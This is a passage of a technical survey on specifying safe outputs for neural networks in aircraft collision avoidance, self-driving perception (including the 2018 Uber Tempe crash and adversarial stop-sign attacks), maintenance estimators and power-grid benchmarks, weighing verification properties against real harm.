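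| Result | Clusters |
| --- | --- |
| Safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
| Safe against some wrong advisories, no answer for the others | 9 |
| No answer for any wrong advisory | 3 |
| Advisory changes found | 6 |

The remaining four clusters have no reported result. Gopinath and colleagues then asked the networks' developers which of the changes were likely to be real errors. The developers suggested looking only at inputs that had the same speeds and relative heading as nearby inputs with correct advice. With this restriction, the tool found no changes in two of the six clusters but still found some in the other four.

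The examples included "strong left" where the right answer was "strong right", the reverse error, and "strong right" where no turn was necessary. All of these are violations under the any-label-change rule. The experts agreed that the errors were genuine but described them as small-range or border cases that were not interesting or crucial enough to matter, even though confusing left with right sounds like the worst error the system could make.

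Their view is plausible because the correct advice has to change somewhere. If an intruder is almost straight ahead, turning either way may avoid it, so a small error in where the network switches from left to right may do no harm. Gopinath and colleagues point out that, more generally, two similar inputs on opposite sides of a legitimate boundary should get different labels. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs and concluded that each input would need its own threshold for an acceptable perturbation.

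The experts' verdict is only a judgement about a few examples from the densest clusters, where the network had the most training data. Gopinath and colleagues don't report simulating what would happen to an aircraft that followed the wrong advice. A wrong turn for one second might be harmless if the system then kept to it but dangerous if the system reversed it a few seconds later, so judging its safety requires following the aircraft over time.

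### Working backwards from a collision

All ten of Katz and colleagues' properties are open-loop, meaning that each places a requirement on a single run of the network, from one input to one output. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property because it concerns the whole system over time, as each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advisories prevents collisions.

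Two of the properties they proved show how much these requirements can differ. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an oncoming intruder is straight ahead, but only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft and closing speeds above 1,900 ft per second. The aircraft will then meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 ft sideways, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near-collision. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder at the same altitude is 250 to 400 ft away, which is already within the 500 ft horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision.

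Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the system avoids collisions. They made several assumptions in its favour:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- The sensors make no errors.

A real system would have to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

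They started from the collisions and worked backwards. To keep the number of cases finite, they first studied a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before running a network. The method has four steps.

1. Divide all the possible collision states into small cells. With coarse rounding there are 1,267,200 cells, each with its own range of positions, speeds and headings, a previous advisory, and a record of whether the aircraft have been flying level with each other.
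2. For each cell, calculate where both aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the system would really have issued the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, they are outside the system's range, and the chain of states is a complete path from normal flight to a collision.

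A path found in this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

The method usually found a real collision path in less than a minute. The paper describes four in detail.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
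| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The ownship was clear of the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The ownship kept turning right and came within 500 ft as the aircraft reached the same altitude |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

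The 140 ft/s case may need a system with a longer range. Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks to cover greater distances, or adding an explicit "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre.

In the 390 ft/s case, a label change probably did cause harm. The networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, so when the intruder is directly behind the ownship, a tiny movement can make the input jump from one end of the range to the other. The advice switched from left to right exactly when this happened, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision. An ordinary local robustness check could easily miss the switch because it covers only inputs that are numerically close, and −180 and 180 are at opposite ends of the range.

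### The tail chase

The 114 ft/s case worried Bak and Tran most. The intruder approaches from behind at the same altitude and nearly ten times the ownship's speed. Judging by their starting positions and speeds, the two aircraft would pass more than 4,000 ft apart if both flew straight.

For the first seven seconds the system advises "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 ft away, it advises a weak right turn. It continues to advise right turns, first weak and later sometimes strong, for 54 seconds. The turns swing the ownship almost 90 degrees and bring it back across the intruder's path. At the end the aircraft are 254 ft apart, a near-collision that wouldn't have happened without the system.

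None of the ten properties applies at any point in this flight. Properties 1 to 4 apply only at ownship speeds of at least 980 ft/s, and the others concern different headings, distances or previous advisories. A network could therefore satisfy all ten and still steer the ownship into the intruder. An eleventh property might help, but its writer would have to know about the situation in advance. Boniol and colleagues wrote a new property about an intruder directly behind the ownship, and all five of their tables satisfy it. However, it covers only intruders no faster than the ownship, so it doesn't apply to the tail chase.

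It is also hard to say which of the 54 advisories was wrong. If the system had advised a single weak right turn and then "clear of conflict", the ownship's heading would have changed by 1.5 degrees. The ownship would have been less than 200 ft off its original course when the intruder passed, and the aircraft would still have missed each other by thousands of feet. A safe output set for one moment must accept or reject that first turn, but whether the turn does harm depends on the advice that follows.

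### A proof for faster aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They rounded positions to 250 ft, speeds to 50 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. The method checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that none leads to a near-collision.

The proof does not refer to the table or to a correct advisory. It allows the networks to output any advisory, and to change it at any time, as long as the aircraft stay apart. It therefore avoids both the false alarms of the any-label-change rule and the gaps between the hand-written properties, at least for the encounters it covers.

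The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks, which might give different advice between the rounded values. An engineer could install the rounded version, which behaves much like a large lookup table, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier. The proof also depends on the same favourable assumptions as before and checks for collisions only once a second. Lowering the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s made the rounded system unsafe. The search at these lower speeds led to the collision at 964 ft/s, which also happens with the original networks. In that collision the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart, just inside the 500 ft limit.

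### What simulations miss

To test whether simulations would have found the same problems, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their favourable assumptions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, each batch contained an average of 17.07 unsafe paths, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe paths in all 150 million encounters.

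The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, no simulated collision involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, but working backwards revealed one at 882 ft/s. The slowest intruder in a simulated collision flew at 928 ft/s, while the intruder in the case where the advice switched sides flew at 390 ft/s.

These rates don't measure the danger in real traffic. Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the system's whole range, which includes encounters that are rare in practice, such as a drone flying at 114 ft/s meeting an aircraft travelling at about the speed of sound. Their rate for level flight also isn't comparable with the near-collision rate of Julian and colleagues' final networks, because Julian and colleagues simulated a different set of encounters and added sensor noise. The networks' rate was 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, about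 13 times as high as Bak and Tran's.

A collision rate also can't show whether the advice caused a particular collision. Engineers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. A system that prevents many collisions can do well on that measure even if it causes a few new ones, as in the tail chase. Regulators are partly responsible for deciding whether that is acceptable, but they can only consider it if somebody has looked for the new collisions separately.

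The experts' verdict on the border cases is consistent with the earlier point that breaking the any-label-change rule isn't by itself evidence of danger. The collisions Bak and Tran found show that passing a list of checks on single advisories doesn't establish that the aircraft will stay apart. Open-loop properties are still useful, since property 8 exposed a fault that needed fixing. But to use them as evidence about collisions, engineers have to connect each output to what the aircraft does next, for example by computing the acceptable errors from the aircraft's dynamics.

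## Self-driving cars: when a wrong label causes harm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its label for her and never labelled her a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data, which record how each change affected the car's plans.

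### From a label to a predicted path

The system labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path using its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane.

The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could work out her path across the road from her movement if it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

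Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's tracking history and treated her as a new object with no past movement. Most of the labels below came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
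| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

All this time she was walking across the road from left to right. At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency.

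The system then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could not have prevented the collision, and in that situation it was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

### Whether a steady label would have helped

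In Uber's software, changing an object's label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" removed the evidence that the object was moving across the road, and changing the label back didn't restore it. Assigning zero to this change in a cost matrix would therefore have been a mistake, though someone might well do so because a car has to avoid both vehicles and bicycles.

A steady label might not have been enough, though. Both times the table shows a label lasting long enough for the system to use a history, it predicted she would travel along the left lane. Those histories covered only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, so it is unclear whether a longer one would have outweighed the goal that came with the label. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the system never identified her as a pedestrian, it ignored the history of an object whose label had changed, and it couldn't assign anyone the goal of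 crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A network that satisfied the any-label-change rule might have reduced the second problem, but not the other two. Even that is doubtful, because a certificate covers small changes to one input, and the car was getting about 20 metres closer to her every second.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and it removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. That version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Since it included all these changes and others, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history helped.

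The repair means that the harm a label change causes can vary from one version of the software to the next. Once the system keeps the history, a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" is probably much less harmful. A cost matrix for the March software would therefore have been out of date by September, even if the classifier and the meaning of its labels had stayed the same.

The labels were only part of the cause. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests. In a later reconstruction with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

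### Missed stop signs that do no harm

In Tempe, changes among labels that all described an obstacle contributed to a death. But a detector can also be wrong most of the time without affecting where the car stops. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied published attacks that alter a stop sign so that an object detector misses it. Earlier studies had counted the video frames in which the detector missed the sign. This one also measured whether the car drove over the stop line.

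They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from distances of 45 down to 4 metres, and calculated how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while the simulator randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the driving system worked normally, including the tracker, which keeps a record of each detected object, and the software that plans the car's movements and controls the brakes.

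The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign at rates between 5% and 71%, averaging about 45%. In tests at 25 to 35 mph, none of them made the car cross the stop line in cases where it stopped properly without an attack.

One reason is the tracker, which keeps a sign on record through short gaps and deletes it only after a set number of missed frames in a row. Suppose that number is six, one of the settings in the study, and that misses are independent. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, the chance of it missing six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one attack hid the sign in only 9.6% of frames just before the car came within that distance. The chance of six misses in a row is then less than one in a million. If the detector misses 98% of frames, the chance is 89%.

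The other reason is that the overall success rates give equal weight to every distance. The highest rate, 71.2%, was against an older detector called YOLOv2. Most of it came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't detect an unaltered stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then revised the attacks to account for the distance at which the detector first detects the sign and the distance the car needs to stop. Between those two distances, a missed sign can affect whether the car stops in time. The table shows the results for the three detectors they tested with the revised attacks. A dash marks speeds they left out because the car did not always stop even without an attack.

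| Detector | Attack | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Runs over the stop line at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv2 | original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% / – / – |
| YOLOv2 | revised | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLOv3 | original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% / 0% / – |
| YOLOv3 | revised | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
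| YOLOv5 | revised | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

The revised attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign slightly less often overall than the original attack on YOLOv2 (70.4% versus 71.2%), but at 25 mph it made the car cross the line in 40% of runs, compared with none for the original. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of danger. The attacks were more effective at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. The 10% figure for YOLOv5 required an extra adjustment to the attack.

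The zero failure rates for the original attacks depend on the car's settings. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, one original attack made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and in 50% with another. Each percentage comes from only ten runs, and zero failures in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Deleting frames independently probably made the car look safer than it was, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it again a fraction of a second later, when the picture has hardly changed.

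Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that today's commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign after detecting it, which they call spatial memorization. They consider this a likely reason why existing attacks succeeded less often than expected. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker must prevent every detection, but a single detection may be enough to plant a false sign. The success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by more than 90 percentage points. Measures that ignore the memory can misjudge an attack's success against the whole system by about 50 points.

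If a car stores the signs it detects, an output specification for single frames could be lenient about missed signs but would need to be strict about false ones. Uber's system had the opposite weakness, because it discarded its earlier observations when a label changed.

### Imaginary objects beside the road and on it

A false detection can also be harmless, depending on where it appears. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) tested DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two detectors that use a pair of cameras to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. They ran each detector on 600 real traffic scenes and passed its boxes to a route planner, which tried to find a path to a point 15 metres ahead in the same lane or a neighbouring one.

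They measured the detectors by average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than 70%. For driving, they recorded how often the planner found a path and how often that path led to a collision with a real object. The safe driving rate combines the two:

safe driving rate = (share of scenes with a path) × (1 − collision rate)

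The experiments used slight perturbations of every pixel and small printed patches that change only part of the picture. The table gives the lane-keeping results, with average precision for the easiest objects.

| Detector | Attack | Average precision | Planner found a path | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGN | none | 70.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | weakest perturbation | 22.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
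| DSGN | patch anywhere in the picture | 63.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN | none | 56.5% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | patch anywhere in the picture | 53.2% | 81.2% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | patch in the direction of travel | 47.8% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |

The weakest perturbation reduced DSGN's precision by more than two thirds but had no effect on its safe driving rate. A patch reduced Stereo R-CNN's precision by about three points and its safe driving rate by 15 points.

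Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where "ghost" boxes, which contain no real object, appeared. Perturbations produced many of them, but almost all were beside the road, where the planner would not send the car. A patch produced only a few, but they could appear on the road and block the car's path. Average precision counts a ghost box beside the road and one in the car's lane as the same error.

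Two further tests support this account. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the roadside in a perturbed picture with the plain texture of the road surface, the ghosts there disappeared, which suggests that perturbations exploit complicated textures. They also compared random patches by position. The safe driving rate for Stereo R-CNN was 74.4% when the patch was on the side the car intended to go, compared with 90.1% when it was elsewhere, which is about the same as with no attack.

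When the car moved into the right-hand lane, the strongest perturbation raised the collision rate from 1.7% to 5.9% with DSGN and from 3.3% to 11.3% with Stereo R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of perturbations on driving as small, which understates it for some manoeuvres. The safe driving rate partly obscures the increase in collisions because it also includes the many scenes in which the planner found no path, with or without an attack.

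Patches mostly kept the planner from finding a path. With a patch in the direction of travel, the planner found a path in 57.5% of scenes instead of 96.4%, while the collision rate rose by less than four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues count the lack of a path as a danger, and a sudden stop on a fast road can be dangerous. But stopping for an imaginary obstacle usually does less harm than hitting a real one, so it would be better to report missing paths and collisions separately. Each test also planned only one path, from a single moment, whereas a real car would update its plan as new images came in. An imaginary obstacle that appeared in only one frame might then cause only brief braking.

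### Specifying a list of boxes

A detector's output is harder to specify than a classifier's because it contains many boxes, each with its own position, label and confidence score. The YOLO benchmark from the 2025 verification contest is one attempt to specify it. Its network, a simplified version of YOLOv2, takes a 52 × 52 pixel image and divides it into a 13 × 13 grid. It outputs five candidate boxes for each cell, or 845 in total, and describes each box with 25 numbers.

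As Kaulen and colleagues describe the rule, an instance is safe if at least one box still predicts the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold, however the picture changes within the allowed limits. Let sᵢ be the confidence of box i, lᵢ its label, r the label of the object and θ the threshold. The core of the requirement is then:

for every allowed x, there is some box i with sᵢ(x) > θ and lᵢ(x) = r.

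This formulation allows a different box to meet the requirement for each allowed picture. Requiring the same box to work for every picture would probably be too strict, since several neighbouring boxes often cover the same object. The description doesn't specify which version the benchmark uses.

The rule is a sensible first step, because a detector that loses an object completely has clearly failed. However, the rule as described does not limit the number of extra boxes. A network that detects a pedestrian correctly but also reports many lorries that aren't there would pass. The rule would therefore miss the ghost boxes that left the planner without a path in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

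The description also does not state how closely the box must fit the object. If the check uses only labels and confidence, a box on the pavement could count as detecting a pedestrian in the road. In a picture with two pedestrians, one could lose its box without causing a violation, as long as the other kept its own.

The overlap test from average precision is an obvious remedy, but it doesn't measure danger very well. It divides the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total volume they cover. Suppose a detector gets everything right except the position of the box. If a person is 60 cm wide and the box is 15 cm too far to one side, the overlap is 45/75, or 60%, which fails the 70% test. If a lorry is 10 metres long and the box is 1.5 metres too far ahead, the overlap is 8.5/11.5, or 74%, which passes. The car behind the lorry would have 1.5 metres less room to brake than its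 software had calculated, whereas the 15 cm error might make no difference.

A specification for driving could apply only to the space the car is about to enter. It could require bounding boxes to cover any part of a real obstacle inside that space, and forbid boxes there when the space is empty. A false detection in a hedge would then be acceptable, and so would a badly fitting box around a parked car two lanes away. The set of safe outputs would depend on the car's speed and intended path, so the specification would need both as inputs along with the image.

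Even this covers only one frame, and the stop-sign tests suggest that many single-frame misses do no harm. If a tracker deletes a sign after six missed frames, the detector could be required to find the sign in at least one of any six consecutive frames. A user could write this output clause in VNN-LIB 2.0 with six copies of the network. The input clause is harder to write because the six pictures must show the same scene from a moving car. Treating them as six unrelated perturbations would allow sequences that no camera could record.

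### Starting from the hazard

Safety standards for road vehicles start from the harm and work back to the model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash resembles the hazards in ISO 21448, since the driving system reported no sensor or component failure during the trip.

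Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the safety requirements for an AI component from those for the vehicle. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, uses similar reasoning. Developers begin with the hazards of the whole system, decide what the component must do to control them, and turn this into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness. They must also justify the claim that meeting these requirements is enough. Neither document defines a set of safe outputs, because that set depends on the vehicle and where it drives.

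Uber knew that people in Tempe sometimes crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported that they occasionally met people doing this, and Uber trained operators to expect it. But the software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. A requirement to recognise people at crosswalks would not have covered the woman either, because the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

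The figures in the NTSB's reports are detailed enough to derive a rough requirement for a case like hers. The hazard is hitting somebody crossing the road, so the car must be able to stop in time.

1. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second.
2. Outside emergencies, the system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the braking could grow by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking.
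3. The car covers about 25 metres in those 1.4 seconds and another 16 before it stops, which makes 41 metres.
4. At 44 mph, 41 metres takes 2.1 seconds. The system must therefore predict at least 2.1 seconds before impact, plus any time it needs for computing, that the person will be in the car's lane.

The prediction at that moment was a bicycle travelling along the left lane, which violates the requirement. Any of the four labels, including "bicycle", would be acceptable as long as the predicted path crossed the car's lane. A change of label several seconds earlier would also be acceptable.

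This requirement applies to the classifier and the path prediction together. A separate requirement for the classifier would depend on how the path prediction works. With the software of March 2018, the label would have to be "pedestrian" and stay the same long enough for the system to calculate a path from her movement. With software that keeps the history, a developer could allow the label to change more often.

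Whether a prediction comes too late also depends on the car's speed and braking. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph and could increase their braking by up to 20 m/s² each second. With the same maximum braking as before, a car would need about 11 metres to stop instead of 41, so a prediction that comes too late at 44 mph could then be early enough.

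## Remaining-life and power-grid estimators: choosing a tolerance

The output specification for a regressor is usually one number, the tolerance, which somebody has to choose. For a braking car, an engineer can use the car's speed and brakes to calculate how late a prediction may come. Many estimators are less directly linked to harm, because their output goes to a maintenance planner, a grid operator or a database.

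### Three requirements for a worn bearing

Collins Aerospace has developed a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft parts such as bearings, meaning how long a part will work before it starts to malfunction. The network takes measurements from several sensors over a short period and outputs a single number. It is the main example in ForMuLA, a joint project of Collins and the EU aviation safety agency (EASA) on proving properties of neural networks. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the 2023 project report, says the estimator is meant for maintenance on the ground. An estimate that is too high could leave a worn bearing in an aircraft, while an estimate that is too low could lead an airline to replace a good bearing. Kaulen and colleagues add that such estimates could also inform pilots during flight, which might require a different tolerance for the same network.

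Collins also contributed the estimator to the verification contest, with three kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Allowed inputs | Safe outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded change | between 2 and 16 input values change, by 5% to 40% | close to the original prediction |
| Monotonicity | measurements shift in one direction by 5% to 20% | no change in the wrong direction |
| Expected range | measurements within given ranges | a remaining life within a given range |

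Only the bounded-change requirement has a tolerance in the usual sense. If the original prediction is 100 hours and the tolerance is 10 hours, the safe outputs are those from 90 to 110 hours.

A monotonicity requirement doesn't need a tolerance. If stronger vibration is a sign of wear, adding vibration should never lengthen the predicted life, because bearings don't repair themselves. When the original prediction is 100 hours, the safe outputs are therefore all those up to 100. A prediction of 101 is a violation, but a sudden drop to 20 counts as safe. Adding the bounded-change requirement narrows the safe range to between 90 and 100 hours.

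The expected-range requirement, like the handwritten properties of ACAS Xu, can use bounds based on knowledge of the part instead of the network's own prediction.

EASA justifies checking such properties by citing its certification objectives, which cover a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, Cofer (2023) explains why the usual checks on aviation software don't help with neural networks. Engineers can normally trace each piece of software to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but a network's parameters don't correspond to particular requirements, and a few tests can easily exercise all of it. Engineers therefore need other evidence that training hasn't introduced unintended behaviour, such as a large change in the output after a small disturbance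 to the input. Cofer uses the aviation term "stability" for the absence of such changes and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

This is a good reason to limit how much the output can change, but it doesn't determine the limit. The contest's description of the benchmark gives percentages for the input changes but no figure for the acceptable output change. It also describes the expected-range properties as varying in complexity with the width of their ranges, which is useful for testing tools but not very informative about maintenance. Some practical knowledge probably did go into the properties, since Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, thank the two people who supplied the bearing data for their feedback on the properties.

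The certificates also cover less than the requirements, which ideally would hold the estimator to being stable and monotonic for every possible input. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces each requirement with a set of local ones around the points in a test dataset, and leaves calculating how much this approximation misses to future work.

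### Early and late predictions

A tolerance of 10 hours in both directions treats a bearing that fails early and a bearing replaced early as equal errors. A well-known score for engine-life predictions does not. It comes from a 2008 data challenge based on NASA's simulated jet engines, which measured remaining life in operating cycles. Let d be the predicted life minus the true life. In the form researchers generally use, the penalty for one engine is

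e^(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative, and e^(d/10) − 1 otherwise.

Predicting 20 cycles too many gives a penalty of e² − 1, or about 6.39, while predicting 20 too few gives e^(20/13) − 1, or about 3.66. The penalty for the late warning is about 75% larger than for the early one.

The score can be turned into a tolerance by setting a maximum penalty p:

−13 · ln(1 + p) ≤ d ≤ 10 · ln(1 + p)

If the largest acceptable overestimate is 20 cycles, the largest acceptable underestimate is 26. For an engine with 100 cycles left, the safe outputs run from 74 to 120. Both ends of this interval are still constants, so it's no harder to verify than one with an equal tolerance on both sides.

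The numbers 10 and 13 suit a contest, but an airline would need to replace them with its own, because the cost of an engine failure relative to an early overhaul depends on where the failure happens and whether a spare engine is available. The penalty also does not depend on how much life is left. A 20-cycle overestimate gets the same penalty whether the engine has 150 cycles left or 15. With 150 left, there is plenty of time to correct the estimate, but with 15 left, the engine may fail before its next inspection.

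Another approach is to attach an interval to each prediction. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2022) does this for the NASA engines with conformal prediction, which works with any model that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the user measures the model's errors on engines kept out of training, finds the size that 90% of the errors stay below, and extends the interval by that amount on both sides of each new prediction. If new engines resemble those measured, the interval contains the true life about 90% of the time.

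Such an interval is wider when the model is less accurate. A planner can schedule an inspection before the interval's lower end, but still has to decide how wide an interval is acceptable and whether 90% coverage is enough. The guarantee covers ordinary errors on similar engines, whereas a robustness certificate covers the worst result of a disturbed measurement.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

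A fixed tolerance can be too loose for small outputs and too strict for large ones, while a percentage tolerance allows almost no change near zero. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues combine the two in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), for a network developed at Airbus. The network estimates the stress at 81 places in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, which would otherwise require a slow simulation. With these estimates, airlines could base maintenance on what each aircraft has been through instead of assuming the worst for the whole fleet.

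The input clause lets each load change by up to 5%. The output clause has two parts, which Ducoffe and colleagues based on the advice of structural engineers:

- If the original prediction is between −10 and 10, it may change by up to 1.
- Otherwise, it may change by up to 5%.

The numbers are on a normalised scale. A plot of the allowed changes is shaped like a bow tie, narrow in the middle and wider towards both sides. The table compares this rule with its two components.

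| Original prediction | Fixed tolerance | 5% tolerance | Bow-tie rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Under this rule, a prediction of 10 may change by 1, but a prediction just above 10 may change by only about 0.5, and the tolerance doesn't return to 1 until the prediction reaches 20. It's hard to think of a physical reason for this drop. Setting the tolerance to the larger of 1 and 5% of the prediction would remove it. Ducoffe and colleagues expect experts to refine the rule, and all its numbers are adjustable.

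The engineers checked 1,000 test points. A point failed if a perturbation could push any of the 81 outputs outside its tolerance. In a network trained for two passes through the data, 442 points failed, and in one trained for 500 passes, 448 failed. The tools proved all the remaining points safe, so for these small networks the engineers didn't have to loosen the tolerance to get an answer for every point.

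The high failure rate may be due to the tolerance rather than to bad networks. Suppose one load adds 100 to the stress at some point and another subtracts 80, for a total of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 76, or 29. The rule allows only 19 to 21, so even a perfect model would violate it. Ducoffe and colleagues chose the same percentage for inputs and outputs, which works for loads that add up like this only if they don't partly cancel. They don't report how many of the failures have this cause, but someone could find out by running the original simulation on the counterexamples and checking whether the stress changes as much as the network predicts.

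The bow-tie tolerance also depends on the network's prediction, which may be wrong. If the true stress is 200 but the network predicts 100, the tolerance is 5 instead of 10. An overestimate makes the tolerance wider than the true stress would. Basing the tolerance on the simulation's result would avoid this for test points that have already been simulated.

### A power-grid threshold adjusted by an attack

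Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost without overloading anything. The calculation is called AC optimal power flow. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a network predicts the solution from the demand at each point in the grid. The specification covers four physical requirements:

- At each point, the power flowing in equals the power flowing out.
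- Each transmission line carries no more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Voltages stay within their range.

The network can't always meet these requirements exactly, so the benchmark tests whether the worst violation is within an acceptable tolerance. It starts from a demand pattern with a known solution that satisfies all the requirements, then lets demand vary slightly. The paper acknowledges that these variations don't exactly follow the laws of physics.

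The proposers had to choose how large a violation to accept, because physical limits determine only where a violation starts. To set this threshold, they ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input to make the violation worse. They changed the perturbation size and the threshold according to whether the attack easily found a counterexample, and it finds none in the finished benchmark.

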